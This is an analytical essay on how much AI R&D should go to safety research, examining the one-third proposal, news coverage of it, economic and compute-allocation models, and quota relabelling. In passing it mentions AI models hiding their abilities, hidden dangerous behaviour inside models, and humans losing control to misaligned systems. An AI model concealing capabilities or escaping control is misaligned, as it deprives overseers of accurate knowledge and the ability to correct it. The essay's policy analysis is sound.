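- alignment, which they describe as getting models to represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify
- systemic safety, which means using machine learning to reduce wider risks, such as cyberattacks on the computers that AI systems run on

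Hendrycks and colleagues want safety to be "a leading research priority". They propose no share of any budget, whether a third or anything else.

The citation probably ended up there through editing. In the 2023 version, it comes in the next sentence, right after the words "Addressing these problems", which fits because the cited paper describes such problems in detail. In the 2024 version, the money is meant to go "towards addressing the above R&D challenges", so the citation may still be meant for the challenges. But it now comes at the end of a sentence containing a number, and readers could easily assume that it supports the number.

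In their 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They also give the example of the internet, whose designers gave little thought to security, so their successors spent decades patching it. This is an argument for starting safety work early, which a company could do on a small budget. It doesn't support spending any particular share on safety, because a company that spent a third could still start too late.

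The paper also contains some evidence about where extra money would be useful. Hendrycks and colleagues rate 12 research problems for importance, neglectedness and tractability, with up to three dots for each. Using machine learning for cyber defence gets three dots for both neglectedness and tractability, which means they thought few people were working on it and a large effort would produce results. Two alignment problems, clarifying which values a system should pursue and avoiding unintended consequences, are rated just as neglected but get only one dot for tractability. This means a large research effort probably wouldn't achieve much yet, perhaps because the field lacks the right concepts or sufficiently advanced models.

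The cited 2021 paper suggests that some safety problems could absorb a lot of money and others could not. It also warns that its ratings apply to the next researcher choosing a topic. If the whole field followed them at once, the neglected problems would "suddenly become overcrowded". The ratings therefore can't be used to assess a recommendation that large companies and funders all move to one-third at once.

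Hendrycks and colleagues support research on fairness, privacy, ethics and policy, but leave it outside the scope of their 2021 paper. Bengio and colleagues count work on bias and ethical use toward the third they call for. The 2021 paper didn't propose a share, but if it had, that share would have covered a narrower kind of work.

The fraction is best understood as a political judgement. It is large enough to require a substantial change at any company whose safety share is a few percent, and simple enough for two dozen people to agree on and newspapers to repeat. It may still be right, but people who quote it should present it as the opinion of a distinguished group rather than the result of a calculation.

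### What "comparable" could mean

Both versions describe the one-third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", and how well that fits depends on how much of the R&D budget goes to neither safety nor capabilities. Let *n* be that part, as a fraction of the whole budget. With safety at exactly one-third, capabilities gets what is left, and:

capabilities-to-safety ratio = (2/3 − *n*) / (1/3) = 2 − 3*n*

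If safety gets a third of the budget and capabilities work gets the rest, the ratio of capabilities to safety spending is 2 to 1. It falls to 1.7 to 1 if a tenth of the budget goes to neither, and to 1.4 to 1 if a fifth does. If a third goes to neither, capabilities and safety get equal amounts, and if more than a third does, safety gets more than capabilities.

The value of *n* is likely to be much higher for some of the organisations the call addressed than for others. A frontier developer spends most of its research money on making models better, so *n* is probably small, and giving a third to safety would leave nearly twice as much for capabilities. A national science agency may fund a lot of research that applies existing AI methods to medicine, farming or the climate. If that research takes up half of its AI budget, giving one-third to safety leaves only one-sixth for capabilities.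 Safety would then get twice as much money as capabilities, which goes well beyond "comparable", though the agency might have good reasons to want that.

"Comparable" could also be read more loosely, as "of roughly the same size". A ratio of 2 to 1 is almost balanced next to Hinton's image of 99 people on one side and one on the other. Taken literally, his June 2023 call for "comparable resources" meant parity, so he endorsed a smaller share in October. But he may have been using the word loosely both times, which would fit his later remark that the share should be "like a third".

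The 2023 version of the paper put the phrase at the end of the sentence, where it could describe the funding the authors wanted for safety in general. The 2024 version put it between dashes, directly after "one-third of their AI R&D budget". The authors evidently saw no contradiction between the two versions.

### What a third would require of a company

The imaginary company from the first section spends $28 million of its $1 billion R&D budget on safety, or 2.8 percent. To reach one-third, it would have to spend $333 million, nearly 12 times as much.

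The company could reach one third in two ways. If it keeps its total budget at $1 billion, it has to cut spending on everything other than safety from $972 million to $667 million, or by 31 percent. If it cuts nothing, it has to raise safety spending to $486 million, half of what it spends on everything else, and its total budget grows by 46 percent. The first option would slow its capabilities research considerably, while the second wouldn't slow it directly but would cost investors another $458 million a year. Bengio and colleagues don't say which they want, though a company would need to know before deciding whether to agree.

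Either way, most of the new money would have to go on compute. The safety team has ten researchers who cost $1 million each, and even 50 of them would cost only $50 million of the $333 million. If a company spends nine times as much on chips as on people, asking it to spend a third of its R&D budget on safety largely means asking it to give safety research more compute. This may be partly why Hinton later stated his own demand in terms of compute.

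A company that acted alone would also face the competition problem that the paper describes. It would have 31 percent less to spend on everything else, or would have to spend much more in total, while its rivals carried on as before. This is a serious weakness in a request that each company can accept or refuse by itself. Joint action or a legal requirement would remove this problem, but the one-third share isn't among the measures that the paper proposes for governments to enforce.

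"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" proposes no way to check whether companies meet the one-third target. It calls on regulators to require whistleblower protections, incident reports, model registration and monitoring of supercomputer use, but none of these would show how a company divides its research budget. A company could also get closer to the target by relabelling work, such as training on human feedback, as safety research.

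Their proposals for regulation could make a fixed share less important. They want developers of the most powerful systems to produce safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. They also want developers to be legally liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. Under such rules, a developer would have to spend whatever its safety case required, which might be 5 percent of its budget for a weak system and more than half for a dangerous one. A one-third share makes most sense as a minimum until such rules exist, or as a way to fund research that no single safety case would justify.

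One advantage of a share over a fixed sum is that it grows with the budget. The *Science* version notes that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. If a company with a $1 billion budget promised safety $333 million a year and its budget grew at that rate, safety's share would fall to 11 percent after one year and less than 4 percent after two. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge has the same flaw as a fixed sum.

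### How the request changed in the news

Several news outlets covered the paper when it came out and changed the request in small ways. TIME stayed close to the original wording, and Insurance Journal mainly changed who the request was addressed to. VentureBeat's article *AI Godfathers Bengio and Hinton* gave three versions, the last nearly identical to the paper's.

| Version | Who should pay | How much | Of what | For what |
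|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | Major tech companies and public funders | At least one-third | AI R&D budget | Safety and ethical use |
| TIME | Major tech companies and public funders | At least one-third | AI R&D budget | Projects that promote safe and ethical use |
| Insurance Journal | AI companies and governments | At least one-third | AI R&D funding | Safety and ethical use |
| VentureBeat, headline | Major tech companies | A third | AI budget | Managing AI risk |
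| VentureBeat, opening | Companies and governments | A third | AI R&D budgets | AI safety |

The most important change is the omission of "R&D" from the headline. Suppose R&D makes up 60 percent of a company's AI budget and serving customers makes up the rest. A third of the R&D budget would be 20 percent of the AI budget, while a third of the whole AI budget would equal about 56 percent of the R&D budget. A reader who saw only the headline would think the request was two-thirds larger than it was.

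The headline and opening of the VentureBeat article omit "at least", which turns a minimum into a target. They also omit "ethical use", so it is no longer clear that work on bias counts. A company's spending on fairness research could satisfy the paper's version of the request, but the case for counting it is weaker under VentureBeat's wording.

A less obvious change in TIME's account is that it describes the paper as calling on governments to act, and lists "ensuring that major tech companies and public funders devote" at least a third of AI R&D to safety among its policy recommendations. That could easily give the impression that the paper wants governments to compel companies to spend the money. The paper addresses the request directly to companies and funders, in a part about technical research, and turns to government measures only in the next part.

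### Objections to the premise

The best-known opponent in the coverage is the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun. VentureBeat reported that he had pushed back against calls for more safety work and argued that current AI risks don't need such urgent measures. He was disputing the urgency of the risks rather than the figure of a third. If he is right, even a tenth of R&D could be too much.

Bengio and colleagues answered this kind of objection in the paper. They accepted that nobody knows how long it will take to develop the abilities AI still lacks. But they thought very capable general systems might arrive within that decade or the next, and pointed out that societies had taken decades to confront climate change. They considered preparing too early a less serious mistake than preparing too late.

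That argument is persuasive for modest amounts, because a few percent of R&D is a small price for insurance against a disaster. It gets weaker as the share rises. A third of a large company's research budget is a lot to spend on a danger that may be 20 years away, especially if researchers in ten years will have better models to study. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer that last point by noting that an accepted proof of the four colour theorem, a famous result in mathematics, went unchallenged for years before somebody found the flaw. If safety methods also need years of testing before anyone can rely on them, waiting for better models would delay their use.

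Some early reactions didn't mention the one-third figure. The coauthor who commented online listed three reasons the paper was worth working on: the mix of Chinese and Western academics, the detailed explanation of the risks, and the joint advice to governments and companies. One person who replied praised the cooperation with Chinese scientists and hoped it would make an arms race less likely. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI announced the paper by Bengio and colleagues with a quotation about job losses, cyberattacks and loss of control. The quotation didn't include the figure or a reason for it.

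When the *Science* version of the 2023 paper appeared seven months later, Jan Brauner, one of its authors, said that the AI world still treated safety and ethics "as an afterthought", according to the University of Oxford (2024). He and his coauthors thought that world leaders had not done enough since the first summit, where they had pledged to govern AI responsibly.

### Other ways to set a minimum

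The historian Yuval Noah Harari, a co-author of the paper, had already called for a tax on major investments in AI in September 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The tax would fund regulation and institutions to keep the technology under control. Unlike with a voluntary commitment to spend a third on safety, companies would have to pay, and the money would go to people who don't work for them. Tax officials would also only have to measure investment, without judging which research counts as safety. But outside institutions may lack the access to the most advanced models that much safety research requires.

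*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a later international statement that builds on a report chaired by Bengio and backed by 33 governments, does not specify a share for safety. It calls for "accelerated investment" so that safety research can keep pace with commercially driven growth in AI capabilities. More people can probably agree to that, but it could require much less spending. If keeping pace means that safety spending grows as fast as capabilities spending, an organisation that spends 2 percent of its AI R&D budget on safety could comply without ever raising that share.

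Plan A, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal, returns to fixed minimums, set as shares of compute. Compute is harder to disguise than money because an auditor can at least establish how many chips a company has and roughly what they are doing. The plan also requires the safety research to be transparent, which may help because outsiders could judge whether the work counts as safety research. The 2023 request left that judgment to the company.

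A fixed minimum may still be a poor way to divide compute over time. Gan models a planner who splits an AI company's computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers during a period of rapid progress. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger. Gan compares rules for when to do the safety work and where its compute should come from.

In his baseline case, the planner can give up 11.5 percent of the services that customers would otherwise receive over the period. Taking the compute for safety from customers and using most of it early achieved nearly all the benefit of the best rule he tested, even though that rule could also cut capabilities research. The result suggests that companies could pay for much of the safety work without taking money from capabilities, and that doing it early matters a good deal. A constant one-third of R&D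 would instead take the money from the research budget and keep the share the same from start to end.

The model rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that a service is equally valuable to customers whenever they receive it, and that all danger ends when the period of rapid progress does. It also assumes that safety knowledge grows with the share of compute spent on safety, not the amount. This is convenient for anyone who wants to regulate shares, but it implies that a small company giving a third of its chips to safety learns more than a large company giving a tenth, even if the large company's tenth is a hundred times as many chips.

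## Whether a lopsided ratio shows that safety is underfunded

One commenter saw hope in Aschenbrenner's figures of 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers, reasoning that humanity has barely tried to solve alignment, rather than tried and failed. Harris used a lopsided ratio to predict a crash. The two could agree on all the numbers and still disagree about how hard the problem is. A field of 300 probably has a lot of easy progress ahead of it if a few thousand good researchers could solve alignment, but it has started dangerously late if the problem needs 50 years of work.

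### What else has to be true

People draw at least four conclusions from a lopsided ratio, and each needs a further premise.

The most modest claim is Hinton's advice that a newcomer can do more good in safety. This follows if returns diminish as a field grows, if the newcomer would be about equally good at either kind of work, and if research can make progress on safety problems at all. The ratio is useful evidence here because the argument depends directly on how small the field is.

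Whether safety is falling behind depends on how much safety work a given amount of capabilities work requires. In a simple model from one online post, things go well if total safety research exceeds total capabilities research divided by a constant, *k*. A ratio of 300 to 1 is well within the safe range if *k* is 1,000, but six times too high if *k* is 50. Nobody knows *k*, and Gan similarly notes in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger.

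Some speakers conclude from a lopsided ratio that developers are reckless. A worldwide ratio can't show this, since it doesn't describe any particular developer. Even a company's own ratio shows recklessness only if a careful company in its position would spend more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reason to think companies may spend too little. Many of the potential harms fall on outsiders, and a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious rival.

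Profit can also encourage investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI to other firms. Those firms bear costs when the AI is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. In the model, competition among these firms generally increased safety investment. But this incentive is weak for harms that cost the buyers nothing, and competition among AI developers may have the opposite effect. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

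If competition is the cause, a low safety share may reflect a race that companies are stuck in rather than careless management. More safety research might not get them out of it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, the model has an equilibrium in which both race, meaning that neither would gain by slowing down alone.

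The last conclusion, that budgets should shift, holds only if each additional dollar moved to safety would do more good there than in its current use, up to the proposed share.

### The neglectedness argument as a formula

A small model shows how much that last premise demands. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a fixed budget goes entirely to safety and capabilities, with *s* as safety's share and *c* as capabilities' share. Suppose also that doubling either share always adds the same amount of value, however large the share already is. Then, with ln as the natural logarithm:

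value = *a* ln(*s*) + *b* ln(*c*)

The weights *a* and *b* express how much good a proportional increase does on each side. A little extra money adds value at a rate of *a*/*s* in safety and *b*/*c* in capabilities. At the best split these rates are equal, because otherwise moving money from one side to the other would help. This gives:

best safety share = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The best capabilities-to-safety ratio is therefore *b* to *a*, the ratio of capabilities' weight to safety's. A ratio of 300 to 1 gives safety too little only if safety's weight is more than 1/300 of capabilities' weight. Spending one-third on safety is right only if capabilities has exactly twice safety's weight.

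The first condition is very easy to meet, which helps explain why a ratio like 300 to 1 sounds damning. With equal weights, the first dollar moved from capabilities to safety would do 300 times as much good in safety as in capabilities. The second condition is much harder to meet, and many people who accept that safety gets too little should still reject one-third. For example, someone who gives capabilities 20 times safety's weight should want a safety share of about 4.8 percent, which is 14 times the share implied by 300 to 1 but only a seventh of what Bengio and colleagues asked for.

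The answer also depends on how quickly returns diminish:

| Value | Best ratio of capabilities to safety | 300 to 1 is right if | One-third is right if |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*√*s* + *b*√*c* (slower) | (*b*/*a*)² | *b* is about 17*a* | *b* is about 1.4*a* |
| *a* ln(*s*) + *b* ln(*c*) | *b*/*a* | *b* = 300*a* | *b* = 2*a* |
| −*a*/*s* − *b*/*c* (faster) | √(*b*/*a*) | *b* = 90,000*a* | *b* = 4*a* |

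A very lopsided split is much easier to justify when returns diminish slowly. If returns don't diminish at all, the whole budget should go to whichever side has the larger weight.

Safety research could also have increasing returns, which the formula can't represent. Half a solution to alignment may be worth little, in which case a small increase in funding would achieve almost nothing and a large one would achieve a great deal. The formula also has no balanced answer if *b* is negative, meaning that capabilities progress does more harm than good. That would be a reason to stop capabilities work, and the current ratio adds little to the argument.

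### Gan's model of safety compute

Gan's model starts with an assumed split of a developer's compute, with 50 percent going to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Safety therefore gets about 9 percent of research compute, slightly more than the roughly 6 percent Anthropic reported.

The model covers the period from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The risk that humans permanently lose control grows with each month that the company runs a dangerous AI system and with each step to a stronger one. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later risk by the same proportion. At the starting rate, about eight months of research halves the remaining risk.

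More compute speeds up learning, but with strongly diminishing returns:

learning = ½ + ½ √(safety share / 5 percent)

At the starting rate, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns by studying the models it has deployed. The second row of this table is Gan's example, and the later rows apply his formula to other shares.

| Safety's share of all compute | Learning, relative to the start |
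|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1 |
| 10 percent | 1.21 |
| 18.3 percent (a third of research compute) | 1.46 |
| 33.3 percent (a third of all compute) | 1.79 |
| 45 percent | 2 |

Doubling the safety share of compute from 5 to 10 percent raises learning by about a fifth. Raising it from 5 percent to one-third takes 6.7 times as many chips and gives about 1.8 times as much learning. The square root and the two halves are assumptions, so the table can't show what a third would achieve at a real company. But it does show why a ratio is a poor guide to results, because the safety share can grow several times over while the pace of safety research less than doubles.

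Gan then calculates how much the extra learning reduces the risk. He starts from a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a year-long pause at the start would lower the probability to 40 percent. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent, with the extra compute taken from customers, lowers it from 75 to 57.7 percent. Doing more of the work early lowers it to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. Under that plan, safety's share starts at more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability.

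The fall from 75 to 51 percent isn't an estimate of what safety funding would do, and Gan says so. A similar plan lowers a starting probability of 25 percent to 14 percent, and one of 5 percent to 2.6 percent. Someone who doubts the starting figure or the effect of the pause has no reason to believe the result. The comparison between steady and early spending is more useful, because the assumed risks are the same for both plans.

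The constant plan also reduces the capabilities-to-safety ratio from 10:1 to about 3.4:1 without taking any compute from capabilities research. Gan finds that the extra safety compute should come from capabilities research instead when that research uses more than about 64 percent of compute, if the other assumptions stay the same. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its 2026 compute spending is for something other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from slowing capabilities work. That conclusion is tentative because not all of the 73 percent goes to research, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

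In the model, moving compute from capabilities research to safety research can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the safety research works. If it produces no knowledge, the risk rises, because the company spends more months running dangerous AI systems without learning anything.

### How much society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers how much a whole country should spend, starting from the roughly $10 million that US policymakers use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual gross domestic product (GDP) per person. Annual spending should be lower than this because the risk unfolds over a decade or more and spending may not remove it.

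Jones's baseline assumes that AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction over the next decade and that money could eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, even if society places no value on future generations.

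| Change to the baseline | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Extinction risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20 percent of the risk | 5.9 |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5 |

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the simulations and zero in 33.1 percent.

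His rule of thumb shows why. Spending nothing is best when:

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1

Here *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is worthwhile. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best policy would be to spend nothing. Spending nothing is also best if the extinction risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

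*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones's work assumes a misaligned superhuman system would harm people, without considering its incentives to help or harm them. If such a system often had reasons to leave people alone, the extinction risk would be lower, and so would the best level of safety spending. Jones partly covers this by allowing for risks close to zero, though his simulations treat every risk between 0 and 2 percent as equally likely.

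Jones's percentages cover anything that reduces the risk, not just research, and in his model the money comes out of what people consume, so they aren't the kind of safety share that the ratio claims describe. A country could follow his advice and leave every capabilities budget unchanged. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes the question as how much money to divert from the AI race to safety research, which is narrower than the question Jones modelled. Jones told Gilson that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

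People have nevertheless used his result to claim a precise shortfall. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarises it as 1 to 8 percent of GDP, or about $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States. An OOM is an order of magnitude, so the title puts the shortfall at more than a thousandfold. The upper dollar figure is wrong by the post's own numbers, because if 1 percent of GDP is $290 billion, 8 percent is $2.3 trillion.

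The thousandfold claim holds if current spending is Harris's $133 million, since $290 billion is about 2,200 times as much. But Harris's figure covers only safety research organisations, while Jones's covers all efforts to reduce the risk. The summary also omits that the best amount to spend is zero in a third of the simulations.

Growiec and Prettner make a similar comparison in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They cite the 1 to 3 percent of AI publications that are on safety, calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if the chance of catastrophe is as low as LeCun's estimates, and call the underinvestment "colossal". But a share of papers can't be usefully compared with a share of consumption. Their 10 percent is also what it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely, and research that only might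 work is worth less than that.

The economic models support the view that society should spend far more if the risk is around 1 percent and money can reduce it, but they can't be used to determine whether an AI company should give safety a tenth of its research budget or a third.

### When safety work speeds up capabilities

Some safety spending, such as on training with human feedback, also makes AI more powerful. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside say organisations should measure both effects. They give the example of methods that detect dangerous behaviour hidden inside a model, which make it safer without making it better at writing code. By contrast, they say, work that improves a model's reasoning mainly makes it more capable, though a company could advertise this as closer adherence to human values because people prefer correct reasoning.

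The online post that introduced the constant *k* treated such side effects as less of a problem. If only the ratio matters, a project helps whenever its share of safety work is higher than the world's. For example, if the world does 97 units of capabilities work and 3 of safety work, a new project that adds one unit of each lowers the ratio from about 32:1 to 24.5:1.

A commenter replied that if the average project does a lot of harm, a project that does a little harm is still harmful. This is a good objection if time is short, because the project's capabilities work brings dangerous systems closer, and a better ratio doesn't make up for the lost time.

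Gan tested, under 13 sets of assumptions, how much these side effects matter to a regulator who must set the compute shares before knowing how safety research works. In one main comparison, the regulator's choice could leave the probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed choice would. Knowing in advance whether safety work also advances capabilities would eliminate this difference, but knowing whether safety research was unusually weak would not reduce it at all.

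If safety work also advances capabilities, the informed regulator would choose more of it. Customers would get better AI systems sooner, so each unit of safety compute would be a smaller loss to them. This result depends on the model's limits on delay and lost services, and someone who wants AI development to slow down would value the side effect differently.

### Whether more money would buy more safety

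Some safety research has to wait for better models. Researchers can't observe how a model hides its abilities until a model can hide them. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks researchers can get much more done on safety with current models than they could a few years ago. If productivity keeps rising, spending a low share on safety now and a high share later might achieve more than spending a constant third.

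In Gan's model, knowledge gained early protects against all later danger, which is a reason not to wait. Safety spending would become a better use of money later, relative to serving customers, only if the productivity of safety research grew by more than 5.5 percent a month, which would nearly double it every year. Amodei's claim is compatible with growth that fast but doesn't establish it.

Money may also grow faster than the supply of good researchers. If Aschenbrenner's 100,300 people were split two to one, about 33,400 of them would work on safety. That is 56 times the 600 technical researchers McAleese counted in 2025, and at McAleese's growth rate of 21 percent a year, the field would take about 21 years to reach that size. Companies can spend safety money on compute instead of people, but if Gan's formula is roughly right, the returns to compute diminish quickly too.

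In one online discussion, an alignment researcher preferred no funding at all to public funding. Asked about $100 billion a year, the researcher predicted that it would attract many projects that had alignment in the title but did nothing to solve the problem. The people running those projects would soon make up most of the field, set its standards and decide who got the next grants. Cancer research has survived similar waste because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, but alignment has no equally clear test.

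Others in the discussion disagreed. One pointed out that machine learning is a huge field with a lot of public funding, yet it still makes good progress. This may be because researchers can quickly test what works and the top conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions. Another cited France, where the state pays for many permanent research posts and mathematicians have won a large share of the Fields Medals, the highest honour in mathematics. The original researcher replied that the alignment problems that can be tested quickly and reliably aren't the ones most likely to kill people.

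The worry about quality is a strong argument against suddenly raising safety's share to a third, but a much weaker one against doubling a share of 1 or 2 percent, because a small field can probably find good uses for a few hundred more people. The ratio can't show at what point extra money stops being useful.

### Relabelling under a quota

A quota gives companies a reason to relabel their work instead of changing it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside suggest that AI companies put at least 30 percent of their research scientists on safety. The imaginary company from the first section has 70 capabilities researchers, 10 safety researchers and 20 who train models on human feedback. If it counts those 20 as safety researchers, its safety share rises from 10 to 30 percent and it meets the target, although nobody does anything differently.

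The company could also shrink its count of research staff. If it reclassified its 70 capabilities researchers as product engineers, 30 researchers would remain, and the original 10 safety researchers would make up a third of them.

In the same paper, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside warn about "safetywashing", or exaggerating a commitment to safety. A company can do this by passing off capabilities progress as safety work, or by publicising its dedication to safety while employing very few people who improve it. They aren't writing about quotas, so the prediction that a quota would make safetywashing worse is based on companies' incentives rather than experience. The prediction is still reasonable, because exaggerating could save a company that missed the target from paying for real research or facing a penalty.

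Auditors could check results instead of labels by testing whether a project improved safety more than capabilities. A company could easily fool this check unless the auditors chose the tests. The check would also be hard to apply to research whose benefits appear only years later.

A quota that companies partly evade can still achieve something. If the imaginary company relabels its human-feedback team as safety, it would still be about four safety researchers short of a one-third quota. Moving four people from capabilities to safety would raise the number of undisputed safety researchers by 40 percent, which is worthwhile but far less than the increase the company's official figures would show.

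### Better ratios without safer AI

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside use the ratio to argue for more safety research, but they also warn that "the proportion of researchers alone doesn't equate to overall safety". They think safety depends on how organisations behave as well as on technical research. In a fictional story in their paper, an AI company's chief risk officer warns that its next model could help hackers. The other executives overrule the officer, who resigns and is replaced by someone who quickly approves the model, so the company's number of safety staff would not have changed. Terrorists later use the model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

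A reply to the online post about *k* argued that even 100 safety researchers for every capabilities researcher might not be enough, because 100 capabilities researchers could build something that killed everyone before 10,000 safety researchers worked out how to prevent it. The reply added that if safety researchers conclude only that a system is too dangerous to build, others may build it anyway. In that case, it argued, a few people with the authority to stop the project would help more than thousands of additional researchers.

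A very small share of researchers working on safety could also turn out to be enough. If 300 researchers found a reliable way to control superhuman systems and every developer adopted it, the ratio would not be a problem even if the other 100,000 kept working on capabilities.
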